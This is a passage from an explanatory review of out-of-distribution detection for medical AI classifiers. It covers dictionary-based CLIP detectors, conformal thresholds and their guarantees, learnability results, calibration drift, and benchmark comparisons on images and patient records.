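The dictionary must also contain words that fit the novel images. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, found that NegLabel chose almost the same words for other familiar collections as for ImageNet, with an overlap of about 90%. Compared with using only the known names, NegLabel lowered the FPR95 by 13 percentage points on ImageNet but raised it by 7 on CIFAR-100 and by 38 on handwritten digits. *NegAS* (2026), a method for detecting objects within images, instead has a language model propose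 the other names. This could produce more relevant words for a specialised field, but like NegLabel, *NegAS* keeps the candidates least similar to the known classes, so it may also lose the near-novel names.

Medical images remain difficult even with additional training. In *DBMF*, Yue, Treanor and colleagues (2026) trained an image-text network on endoscopy images of normal tissue and anatomical landmarks, and treated images of disease and treatment as novel. On the harder of their two collections, FPR95 was 64% for the text comparison alone and 61% for a Mahalanobis distance computed from image features. Adding the two scores reduced it to 52%, which was better than any of the 11 existing methods they compared but still let through about half of the novel images.

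### What "novel" means after pretraining

CLIP's training images almost certainly included many aeroplanes, but Jiang and colleagues count an aeroplane as novel because it belongs to none of the classes on the list. By this definition, adding a name to the list can make a case familiar without any change to the network or its training data.

When deciding whether to withhold a recommendation, the list of possible answers often matters more than the pretraining data. The X-ray classifier cannot recommend "sarcoidosis" if the list omits it, even if the pretraining data included the disease. Such pretraining can only help the detector detect that none of the answers fits. Defining out-of-distribution cases by the list also suits covariate shift, since a pneumonia X-ray from a new scanner still matches a name on the list if the network recognises the pneumonia.

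But a good result on aeroplanes shows that a detector can recognise things covered in its network's pretraining, and is only weak evidence of how it handles things that were absent. Suppose a lung disease first appears after pretraining has ended. The network was trained on no images of it, the dictionary has no name for it, and the closest match for its X-rays may well be "pneumonia". To estimate how often the detector would miss such cases, a hospital would need test images of conditions that it knows were absent from pretraining. These are hard to find when developers do not publish their pretraining data, and even public collections overlap in unexpected ways. De la Jara and colleagues found the same photograph in ImageNet and in a collection that researchers commonly use as a source of novel images.

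## Setting the threshold and what can be guaranteed

A novelty score only ranks cases, so developers still have to choose the threshold above which the system withholds its recommendation. The cost rule would settle the choice if a hospital knew its losses and how common each kind of novel case was, but hospitals rarely know this. Developers do have familiar cases, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that these are enough to control how often the system withholds on familiar cases, but not to weigh that rate against the novel cases it misses.

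### The 95% convention

Developers usually set the threshold to let through 95% of familiar cases. They compute the novelty score of every case in a calibration set of familiar cases kept out of training, and put the threshold at the 95th percentile. FPR95 is measured at this threshold, although *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) notes that some studies instead set the threshold to catch 95% of novel cases and report the share of familiar cases withheld. FPR95 figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

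Suppose a hospital uses the 95% threshold on 10,000 cases, of which 100 are novel, and the detector's FPR95 is 60%.

| | Familiar | Novel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation given | 9,405 | 60 | 9,465 |
| Recommendation withheld | 495 | 40 | 535 |

The system gives a recommendation for most of the novel cases. Of the 535 cases where it withholds one, only 40 (7.5%) are novel, so a doctor who looks into the reasons will find about 12 familiar patients for every novel one.

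In general, if π is the share of novel cases, t the share of them that the system withholds on, and a the share of familiar cases it withholds on, then:

share of withheld cases that are novel = πt / (πt + (1 − π)a)

If 10% of the hospital's cases were novel instead of 1%, novel cases would make up 47% of those withheld. A better score would help much less. Even if the detector caught all 100 novel cases, they would make up only 17% of those withheld, because the threshold would still withhold 495 familiar cases. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the same formula to detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alerts would be correct. A combination of detectors had a false-alarm rate 9.4 times as high, and only 13% of its alerts would be correct.

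Withholding on a familiar case can still be useful, since some of those 495 recommendations may have been wrong. With the costs used earlier (0.2 for withholding and 1 for a wrong recommendation), the threshold is better than never withholding if more than 67 of them, or about 14%, would have been wrong. The 95% convention is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't take this into account, and a hospital has no particular reason to adopt it.

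### Conformal p-values

The 95th percentile of a small calibration set may differ from the true one by chance. A conformal p-value allows for this. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, define it for a set of n calibration cases as:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If n is 99 and two calibration cases have higher scores than the new case, p = 3/100 = 0.03. A system that withholds its recommendation whenever p is at most 0.05 would do so here. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean the case has a 3% chance of being familiar. In the hospital example, most cases above the threshold are familiar.

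The p-value guarantees that the system will withhold on at most 5% of familiar cases on average. The proof assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as it is when they all come independently from the same distribution. If the new case is familiar and no scores are tied, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. Its p-value is its rank from the top divided by 100, so p is at most 0.05 only when the score is among the five highest, which has a 5% chance. Ties can only raise p, which makes withholding less likely. The same argument works for any n and any limit α.

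The proof also requires developers to finalize the score before they use the calibration set. If they trained the detector on the calibration cases, those cases would probably get lower scores than new cases of a familiar kind. With n calibration cases, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a system with fewer than 19 could never withhold at the 0.05 level.

The proof does not cover novel cases, so the guarantee sets no minimum on how many of them the system will catch. If the novelty score were a random number, the system would withhold its recommendation on about 5% of familiar cases and 5% of novel ones. With the density model that rated house numbers as more familiar than the kind of photograph it was trained on, the system would probably catch even fewer novel cases, and the guarantee would still hold. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies conformal p-values to a classifier that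 screens emails, likewise notes that they only help set the threshold and do not make a score any better at telling cases apart.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that a user with an "unlucky" set may get too many false alarms for as long as they use it. If many hospitals each calibrated on 99 familiar cases and withheld recommendations at p ≤ 0.05, about 44% would withhold on more than 5% of familiar cases in the long run, and about 9% on more than 8%.

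Bates and colleagues therefore construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of users, such as 90%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) does something similar by lowering the limit on p. To be 90% sure of withholding on at most 5% of familiar cases, a hospital would have to lower the limit from 0.05 to 0.02 if it had 99 calibration cases, or to about 0.04 if it had 999. Lowering the limit means catching fewer novel cases.

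A hospital may care more about what share of the withheld cases are really novel. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this share for a batch of m cases. It ranks their p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k cases with the lowest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that the expected share of familiar cases among those flagged is then at most α, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) provides upper limits on this share that hold for many thresholds at once.

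The procedure needs a score that separates unfamiliar cases well. To flag 40 of the hospital's 10,000 cases with α = 20%, the 40th-smallest p-value must be at most 40 × 0.2 / 10,000 = 0.0008. That requires at least 1,249 calibration cases and a score that ranks 40 cases above nearly all the familiar ones. When Hennhöfer and colleagues tried the procedure on a standard anomaly-detection dataset, it caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of the flagged cases were false alarms. With a detector that has an FPR95 of 60%, the procedure might flag almost nothing. It also needs the whole batch at once, and the versions that decide case by case are even more conservative.

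### "Don't know" in emergency triage

Conformal methods can also withhold a recommendation because the answer is uncertain. Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich (2025), in *I don't know*, used one at emergency triage to predict patients' disposition, meaning where they go next, such as to a ward or home, with records of 560,486 adult visits to three hospitals between 2014 and 2017. Conformal prediction usually gives each possible answer a p-value and rules out the answers with low ones. If this leaves no answer or more than one, the model can output "Don't know".

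| Model | "Don't know" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Never | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Conformal, 60% confidence | 4.9% | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Conformal, 90% confidence | 34.5% | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases the model identifies, and specificity is the share of negative cases it rules out. The improvement is large at 90% confidence, but the model then leaves a third of patients to the staff. These are presumably the hardest patients to predict, so the rest would be easier for any model.

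The study measured uncertainty rather than novelty. Its test patients were a random sample of visits from the same records, so they were similar to the training patients by design, and the 34.5% were patients whose disposition was hard to predict. A patient with a disease that first appeared in 2020 could still look like an ordinary patient with an obvious disposition, and the model would then make a confident prediction. Conformal p-values can also test for novelty, as in the sepsis alert COMPOSER, but only if they are computed from a score that measures novelty.

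### When detection can be learned

A conformal threshold guarantees nothing about novel cases, so any guarantee about them has to come from the detector. By the theorem of Franc and colleagues described earlier, no method that learns from familiar cases alone works for every possible pair of distributions. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined which restrictions on the distributions would make detection possible. They call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, some algorithm trained only on familiar cases gets arbitrarily close to the best result its type of model allows.

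One obstacle is overlap between familiar and novel cases. Suppose that 20% of familiar X-rays and 50% of novel ones show the same kind of haze, and that the rest are easy to tell apart. A detector that lets hazy images through misses half of the novel cases, while one that stops them withholds the recommendation for a fifth of the familiar ones. Stopping them causes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 29% of cases are novel. Because the training set contains only familiar cases, no amount of training data can show which choice causes fewer mistakes.

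Detection can still fail when familiar and novel cases do not overlap, because a finite training set leaves gaps between its cases, and a gap may contain either a rare form of a familiar disease or a new disease. Fang and colleagues proved that if the familiar and novel cases can come from any two distributions that do not overlap, detection with ordinary fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that meeting it gives little assurance that a training set of realistic size will be enough.

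Their results are more encouraging for far novelty, where the novel images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version of the paper, proves similar results for AUROC, which does not depend on the share of novel cases, so not knowing that share is only part of the problem.

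*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows how a detector can avoid ever letting a novel case through if every novel case is more than some known distance τ from every possible familiar case. The detector lets through any case within τ of a training case and withholds on the rest. It withholds on fewer familiar cases as the training set grows. If the familiar cases also lie within a region of limited size, developers can work out in advance how many training cases they need. That number can be enormous when each case has many features, because the training cases have to cover the whole region.

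They also show that detection can be learnable without a fixed gap if the familiar or the novel cases have a sufficiently smooth density. But they disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues by showing that an absence of overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the required number of training cases may differ from one distribution to another. A gap is plausible when a chest classifier is given a hand X-ray, but much less so when it is given a case of sarcoidosis, which can look like tuberculosis.

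### Guarantees that use unlabelled cases

The results above concern detectors that learn only from familiar cases. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) obtained a stronger guarantee in *Beyond Perturbations* by also using unlabelled test cases, the cases the system has to judge. These may come from any distribution, and in one version of the theorem an adversary chooses them. The guarantee limits both the share of test cases that receive a wrong answer and the share of familiar cases on which the system withholds an answer.

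Take a classifier that labels lung scans as normal or abnormal, trained before COVID-19 existed. The algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It trains a classifier h on the labelled scans.
2. It searches for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on every training scan but disagrees with it on many of the test scans.
3. It withholds on all scans where the two disagree, then searches again among the rest.
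4. It stops when no alternative disagrees with h on more than a small share ε of the test scans.

If the classifier h labels the COVID-19 scans "normal", another classifier that labels them "abnormal" may fit the training scans equally well. The correct label then can't be determined from the training data, so the algorithm withholds its prediction for those scans. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such scans may look normal individually but suspicious as a group, so a detector that judges each scan separately would miss them.

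This works because the true labelling rule is one of the possible alternatives. Suppose h were wrong on more than ε of the test scans still being answered. The true rule would disagree with h on those errors but agree with it on every training scan, because h made no mistakes there, so the search would not have stopped. The algorithm also never withholds on a training scan, and with enough training scans it will rarely withhold on new familiar ones.

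This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The right label for a given input must be the same in training and in use, and it must be one the classifier can give. "Abnormal" is a correct label for a COVID-19 scan, but a classifier with four diagnoses has no correct label for sarcoidosis.
- The true rule must belong to the chosen type of classifier. If even the best classifier of that type is wrong on 1% of cases, errors and withholding together may be on the order of 10%, the square root of 1%.
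- The algorithm must be able to find the best-fitting classifier for any set of labels, which can take impractically long even for simple types.
- A batch of test cases must be available. A hospital that needs each answer immediately could still run the check every night and review the scans it flags.

The amount of data required is also large, and it grows with d, the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of classifier is. For d = 10 and 100,000 cases each of training and test data, the theorem guarantees, with 95% probability, at most about 20% errors and 10% withholding on familiar cases. A million of each would lower these limits to about 7% and 3%. Neural networks have a far higher d. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that every method needs on the order of d/ε² cases in general, compared with about d/ε for ordinary learning.

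The theorem also does not limit the share of test cases on which the system withholds its recommendation. That share is at most the share for familiar cases plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of cases. If the test cases are entirely different, the distance is 1 and the system may withhold on all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using the method when the system would withhold mostly on one group of people, such as those with darker skin if it was trained on lighter faces. They recommend collecting more varied training data instead.

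Later work tried to make the computation faster. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets the algorithm reject a whole test set instead of single cases. The algorithm might compare the averages and correlations of the test inputs with those expected in training, and give answers only if they match. Whenever it accepts, its error is low, and it must accept if the training and test distributions are the same. It runs efficiently for several simple types of classifier, including those with a flat boundary, but it requires the training inputs to follow a convenient distribution such as a Gaussian. Because it rejects whole test sets, one cluster of unusual patients could also make it withhold recommendations for everyone else in the batch.

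Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that rejecting whole test sets is about as hard as choosing which individual cases to reject when nothing is known about the training distribution, although it seems easier. Even for flat boundaries, an efficient method would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. One way around this is to let the algorithm query the labels of training inputs of its choice before it receives the test cases.

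The other way is to keep the assumption about the training inputs. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) did this and made case-by-case withholding efficient for several types of classifier. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to more complex rules, such as "fever and cough, or low oxygen". Real X-rays do not follow a Gaussian distribution, so none of these theorems yet gives a hospital a guarantee for its classifier.

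### When the calibration set ages

A conformal threshold needs much weaker assumptions, but even these fail when a hospital changes how it works, for example by buying a new scanner or starting to admit older patients. The resulting cases still count as familiar under the mainstream convention, but they often get higher novelty scores than the calibration cases did, so the system withholds recommendations more often.

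*ConformalGuard* shows that if the total variation distance between the old and new familiar cases is ε, the system withholds its recommendation on at most a share α + ε of the new ones. With α = 5% and ε = 10%, the hospital in the earlier example might withhold on up to 1,485 familiar cases instead of 495.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) measured the effect in 96 settings with image, text and document data. Thresholds set on training data to flag 10% of familiar cases actually flagged 19.4% of those in the test data, while thresholds set on held-out test data flagged 10.0%. Adjusting for a change in the average features did not help, because the change was in their spread. Some of the gap may also come from calibrating on the training data, which the conformal method does not allow.

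The obvious remedy is to collect a new calibration set regularly, and after every change to the model. But *ConformalGuard* points out that the cases a hospital has confirmed as familiar are not a random sample. Suppose a hospital recalibrates using only cases that its detector let through. Their scores are all below the old threshold, so the new 95th percentile is lower, and the system withholds on 9.75% of familiar cases instead of 5%. After four such recalibrations, it would withhold on 23%, even if the hospital's patients had not changed. To avoid this, the calibration set must also include familiar cases on which the system withheld.

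Detectors that update themselves from unlabeled incoming cases can fail faster. Balachandran studied detectors that store the most unusual recent cases as examples of novelty. When novel cases are rare and arrive in clusters, many batches contain none, so the detector stores unusual familiar cases instead. Similar familiar cases then get higher novelty scores, and the detector stores more of them. Within a few batches, over 90% of the stored examples were familiar. When at most 10% of cases were novel, AUROC averaged 0.163 lower than for the same detector without updates. Comparing each candidate with a fixed set of familiar cases prevented the collapse, but detection was no better than without updates.

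Balachandran also found a way to correct an ageing threshold without labels, and proved that any such correction can make the system miss novel cases. For example, a system might receive 1,000 new X-rays and be allowed to withhold its recommendation on at most 10% of familiar cases. Of these, 950 are ordinary, and the strangest tenth of them, 95 images, show a certain haze. The other 50 show the same haze, caused by either a new scanner or a new disease. If the cause is the scanner, all 1,000 cases are familiar and the system may withhold on at most 100. It cannot tell the 145 hazy images apart, so it can withhold on at most 69% of them on average. If the cause is a disease, the images look the same and the system treats them the same way, so it catches at most 69% of the 50 novel cases on average. More unlabelled X-rays of the same kind would not raise this limit, but diagnosing some of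 the hazy cases could show which explanation is right.

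## How well detectors perform on novel cases

A hospital can't work out from theory how many sarcoidosis patients its detector will catch, so developers have to test detectors on cases they know to be novel. Published results range from perfect detection to worse than guessing, sometimes for the same detector. Much of this variation comes from which cases the testers choose as familiar and which as novel.

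### From wrong uploads to near novelty

The easiest tests use the wrong kind of image, such as a hand X-ray uploaded by mistake. A system that looks for disease in fundus images (photographs of the back of the eye) may receive a chest X-ray or a photograph of the outside of the eye. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), by a team at the medical software company VUNO, compares two ways to catch such mistakes. One is a set of 100 decision trees that use 39 hand-designed measurements, such as how round the retina looks and whether the corners of the image are dark. The other is a neural network, ResNet-18. The team trained and internally tested both methods on about 46,000 images, of which about 9,000 were fundus images and the rest included brain scans, X-rays, skin photographs and endoscopy images. Both methods had an AUROC of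 1.000 in the internal test and again on about 15,000 further images.

At the lowest resolution, the trees took 31 milliseconds per image and the network took 183 on the same kind of processor. But loading the model and the image took 173 of the network's 183 milliseconds. The remaining work took the network 10 milliseconds and the trees 16, so a hospital that kept the network in memory would gain little from switching to trees.

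The result is good evidence that a simple filter can stop wrong uploads, but very weak evidence about how well it would detect unseen diseases, because a fundus image with an unfamiliar eye disease is still round with dark corners. Both methods also learned from labelled non-fundus images, and the paper lists the same skin and endoscopy collections as sources for both training and the further test.

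Detectors perform much worse on harder tests. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, version 1.5 of the OpenOOD tests has two near-novel collections, SSB-hard and NINCO, and three far-novel ones. De la Jara and colleagues ran the same CLIP-based detectors on these five collections and on four older ones that researchers usually treat as far novelty. The average FPR95 of NegLabel, which compares an image with thousands of additional names, was 26% on the older collections and 46% on the newer ones. For MCM, a softmax score for CLIP, it rose from 43% to 60%. The best detector in their main comparison, a later relative of NegLabel, let through about 42% of the newer images. Since three of the five newer collections are far-novel, the figures for SSB-hard and NINCO alone are probably higher.

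OpenMIBOOD is a similar collection for medical images. In *DIsoN*, Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025) used the collection's tissue images to test a new detector, which trains a network to tell each new image apart from the training images of its predicted class. The fewer rounds of training this takes, the more novel the image. The classifier had learned to recognise dividing cells in one set of tissue slides. The near-novel images came from slides that differed in scanner, stain or cancer type, and the far-novel ones came from two unrelated medical applications.

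| Score | Near: FPR95 | Near: AUROC | Far: FPR95 | Far: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 92% | 0.55 | 64% | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83% | 0.63 | 39% | 0.90 |
| ViM | 82% | 0.64 | 30% | 0.93 |
| PALM | 89% | 0.65 | 1% | 0.99 |
| DIsoN | 81% | 0.69 | 5% | 0.98 |

PALM, which trains the classifier to group each class around several typical examples, let through only 1% of far-novel images but 89% of near-novel ones. A hospital that tested it only on far-novel images would greatly overestimate how well it detects novel cases. DIsoN did best on near-novel images but still let through four out of five, and it takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes per image.

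The near-novel figures are less alarming than they look, because much of the novelty is covariate shift. A different scanner changes how a cell looks in the image, but not whether it is dividing. The mainstream convention would allow the system to answer in such cases if the classifier could still classify them correctly, but the table doesn't show whether it could.

Wagner and colleagues also tested small objects that were absent from training: pacemakers on chest X-rays, rulers on skin photographs and text on ultrasound images. The softmax score had an FPR95 of 100% in all three tests. DIsoN averaged 56%, the best of the eight methods they compared.

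### Red ink and black ink

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that small novel objects in an image can be easier to detect the more they resemble the training data, although researchers usually assume the opposite. The paper names the effect after a psychology experiment in which many people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later experiments found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching.

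The Oxford team trained classifiers to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using about 25,000 images without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then labelled 11,355 artefact images by colour and tested detectors on images that contained ink or colour charts. The average lesion is reddish brown, so red ink resembles it more than green, purple or black ink does. Even so, Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of about 0.86 for red ink and 0.70 for the other three colours together.

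The correct diagnosis was still among the possible outputs, but purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points compared with familiar images, and black ink lowered it by 9 points. A detector that missed these images therefore let through many wrong recommendations.

To see how general the effect was, the team tested 40 detection methods, in 3,795 combinations of settings, on three types of network and seven benchmarks, which also included chest X-rays and photographs of pills and metal nuts. On the real skin images, methods based on features lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the artefact's colour differed from the lesion's, while methods based mainly on the classifier's output lost 1.5 points. Only one method, which rebuilds images with a diffusion model, avoided a loss in all three skin tests. For metal nuts, the nearest-neighbour score fell from 0.71 to 0.37,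 but that figure is imprecise because there were only 16 novel images.

Images with red artefacts might differ from the others in something besides colour, for instance because they came from a different clinic. To check this, the team recoloured the charts while keeping their texture. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave green, blue, black and grey charts the average colour of a lesion. Most methods were again better at detecting the charts that matched the lesions, even though these had originally been green, blue, black or grey.

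An experiment with chest X-rays tested the role of the classifier more directly. The classifiers identified enlarged hearts, and hearts appear bright on X-rays. When the team added small squares to the images, Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones, with an AUROC about 6% higher. The team then reduced the brightness of the hearts to a third and trained new classifiers on the altered images. Dark squares were now easier to detect, by about 4%. This is the most convincing part of the study, because the kinds of square were the same and the new classifiers had simply been trained to recognize darker hearts.

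Their explanation is that Mahalanobis distance discounts deviations in directions where familiar cases vary widely. They found that the directions most sensitive to the artefact's colour tended to be those in which familiar images already varied a lot, with a rank correlation of 0.47. A large change of colour may therefore add little to the score. The nearest-neighbour score can have a similar problem, because a case shifted in a direction where the training cases are widely spread may end up close to another training case. The correlation is only moderate, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

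The team used this explanation to design a repair. They identified the five feature directions most sensitive to colour, using the images with colour charts, and removed them. When they applied the same change to the images with ink, the gap between colours shrank for several feature-based methods. It is encouraging that the repair worked on a kind of artefact that had not been used to design it. But the team already knew that colour was the problem and had examples of coloured artefacts. To use the same approach, a hospital would need to know which irrelevant property to look for.

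Randomly changing the colours of the training images was less reliable. A mild version raised the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC to 0.90 for red ink and 0.77 for the other colours, but made some other methods worse at detecting red ink. A strong version also reduced the classifier's accuracy on familiar images by 5.5 points.

### Patient records

Many medical systems use tables of measurements instead of images. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data*, studied models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. Their data came from the first 48 hours of 21,139 stays in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. They left one group of patients out of training at a time, then checked whether a detector gave that group higher scores than the other test patients. The detectors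 included an ensemble of five neural networks and a variational autoencoder, whose reconstruction error served as the score.

For most groups, the ensemble's AUROC was close to 0.5. It did better on emergency admissions, but when planned admissions were missing from training, it scored them as more familiar than the ordinary test patients. The autoencoder had an AUROC above 0.5 for every group and was clearly better at detecting unfamiliar admission types, sexes and ethnic groups. All the methods performed about equally on patients with diseases that were missing from training, and Meijerink and colleagues concluded that unforeseen diseases might be especially hard to detect in such data.

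The difference was largest for corrupted records. When the team multiplied one measurement by 10 or 1,000, the autoencoder detected the change, but the ensembles on average became more confident. The team explains this with the example of a patient whose recorded temperature is 100 °C. A model that has learned that fever raises the risk of death may confidently predict an extremely high risk, and so may every other model in the ensemble.

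These results don't count against ensembles in general. The team scored each patient by the entropy of the average prediction, which mixes ambiguity with disagreement between the networks, and disagreement alone might have done better. The ensembles also tended to be confident about groups for which the model predicted well, such as planned admissions, where withholding predictions because the group was new would have been a mistake. The autoencoder was better at detecting novel patients but was not a better guide to which predictions were reliable. When the team withheld predictions for the patients with the highest autoencoder scores, the remaining predictions separated survivors from non-survivors slightly less well than before.

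Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, got better results with records from an intensive-care unit in Amsterdam. They used patients on their last day before discharge as the familiar cases. A density model from the same family as Glow had an AUROC above 0.90 for COVID-19 patients, and autoencoders exceeded 0.70. But the density model also exceeded 0.90 for patients with only suspected COVID-19, some of whom presumably did not have it. It may have detected how ill the patients were, or how the hospital recorded data during the pandemic, rather than the disease itself.

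*Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2025) also used MIMIC-III to compare an ordinary ensemble with SNGP, a type of network designed to be more uncertain the further a case is from the training data. Both predicted deaths with an AUROC of about 0.85. The study created novel records by replacing some or all of a patient's entries with random numbers or with entries from other patients. It set the threshold to flag 30% of familiar patients.

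| Altered records | Missed by the ensemble | Missed by SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 1.6% | Under 0.7% |
| Entries from other patients | 33.7% | 22.3% |

At a threshold that withholds recommendations for 30% of familiar patients, a score unrelated to novelty would miss 70% of the mixed records, so both methods did better than chance. But 30% is a high rate of withholding for familiar patients, and SNGP still missed more than a fifth of the mixed records. The team acknowledges that these records may contain combinations that no real patient would have. A patient with a new disease has a consistent record, which may be harder to detect.

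### Why the best detector changes

De la Jara and colleagues ran seven CLIP-based detectors on 17 sets of familiar images to test whether one detector was best on all of them. If one were, a hospital could choose it from published results. For most sets, the novel cases came from the same pool of OpenOOD photographs, but the CIFAR collections and the handwritten digits had their own novel images. The table gives the FPR95 for four of the detectors on six of the sets. The bottom rows cover 16 sets, leaving out one that overlapped with the pool of novel images.

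| Familiar images | MCM | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61% | 75% | 96% | 47% |
| Bird species | 23% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Satellite images | 98% | 61% | 0% | 38% |
| Paintings | 90% | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits | 32% | 24% | 0% | 70% |
| **Average of 16 sets** | 56% | 51% | 35% | 37% |
| **Worst of 16 sets** | 98% | 100% | 96% | 89% |

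Mahalanobis distance had the best average but missed nearly all the novel images when ImageNet was the familiar dataset. All seven detectors had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one set. When the team replaced CLIP with two other image-text networks, the best of five detectors changed in 7 of 13 comparisons.

They explain many of these reversals by two properties of an image's similarities to the class names. The level is the highest similarity, and the sharpness is how far the highest similarity exceeds the average. For example, an image with similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.28 to three names has a higher level but less sharpness than one with 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The maximum logit depends on the level, whereas MCM depends on the sharpness and not the level.

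Familiar ImageNet photographs usually match one of the 1,000 names much better than the rest, so the sharpness of the match helps distinguish them from novel images. Even familiar satellite images do not match any name sharply, and MCM fails to flag 98% of the novel ones. For birds, the level of the match scores separates familiar from novel images almost perfectly.

For the satellite image set, the audit used ordinary photographs as novel cases, so the 0% for Mahalanobis distance concerns far novelty. The audit does not show how well a detector would recognise an unseen type of satellite image. Some of the novel photographs may also show familiar classes, since the team did not remove all overlaps. Even so, the rankings change enough that choosing a detector based on ImageNet results is unsafe.

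To fix this, the team ranks each image against familiar ones by its original score, level and sharpness, and uses whichever rank is the most unusual. In their main test on five sets, this reduced MCM's average FPR95 from 43% to 31%. It also shrank the gap between the best and worst of five detectors from 30 points to 3, so the choice of detector mattered less. However, they had developed the method on smaller versions of the same five sets. With the two other networks, the method improved MCM's average but worsened its results in 5 of 10 individual tests.

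A detector can also fail by ranking cases in the wrong order. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) compares nine detectors, all using the same CLIP network, on photographs and on tissue from the colon and rectum. In the tissue test, five tissue types were familiar and others were novel.

| Score | AUROC, nature photographs | AUROC, tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| MCM | 0.98 | 0.31 |
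| Energy | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.93 | 0.80 |

An AUROC of 0.30 means that the familiar tissue gets the higher novelty score in 70% of pairs. At most thresholds, such a system would withhold its recommendation more often on familiar cases than on novel ones. When the same types of tissue came from other scanners and hospitals, the energy score's AUROC rose to 0.68, while the softmax score's stayed far below 0.5.

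*SABRE* uses a small set of labelled cases from the site where the system will be used to find such failures. It gives each detector a weight of 2 × AUROC − 1, or zero if that is negative. On this tissue, Mahalanobis distance would get a weight of about 0.59, and the other three scores in the table would get zero. Three language models then select which detectors to run on each image and combine the evidence.

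Averaging all nine detectors equally gave an AUROC of 0.69, and weighting them raised it to 0.79. Letting the language models choose up to three detectors per image gave 0.76, but choosing at random with the same weights gave the same score, so the gain over equal averaging came from the weights. The best single detector scored 0.80, so a hospital could probably do as well by using the labelled cases to pick one detector. Fifty labelled images were enough to rule out the four detectors that ranked this tissue in the wrong order.

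Those 50 images included novel tissue from the same collection as the test. The method can therefore show that a detector fails on kinds of novelty the hospital already knows about, but a different detector might fail on a new disease.

### How a benchmark can mislead

An AUROC below 0.5 may also come from a mistake in the test, as with the 0.326 mentioned earlier. Balachandran explains the mistake in *Decodable but Not Detectable*. The classifier sorted scanned documents into types, and the evaluator chose memos as a difficult novel type because they resembled the others. But the classifier had learned from memos, and the detector's set of familiar documents also contained them. The detector correctly treated memos as familiar, and the benchmark counted this as an error.

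Balachandran corrected the test in two ways. One was to replace memos with advertisements, which were absent from the training data. This raised the AUROC to 0.936 without retraining. The other was to remove memos from the training data and train new classifiers, which gave the corrected AUROC of 0.911 for memos.

This kind of mistake leaves a recognisable pattern. A classifier that has learned from memos has features that distinguish them from other documents, so a simple test model given the labels "familiar" and "novel" can separate the two groups perfectly. Ordinary detectors, which lack those labels, do badly. When a class is truly novel but hard to detect, the model with labels usually separates the groups less well. For one such class of online discussions, it reached an AUROC of only 0.88, while the ordinary detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60. The proposed check therefore raises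 an alarm when the model with labels is almost perfect and the best ordinary detector scores below 0.65.

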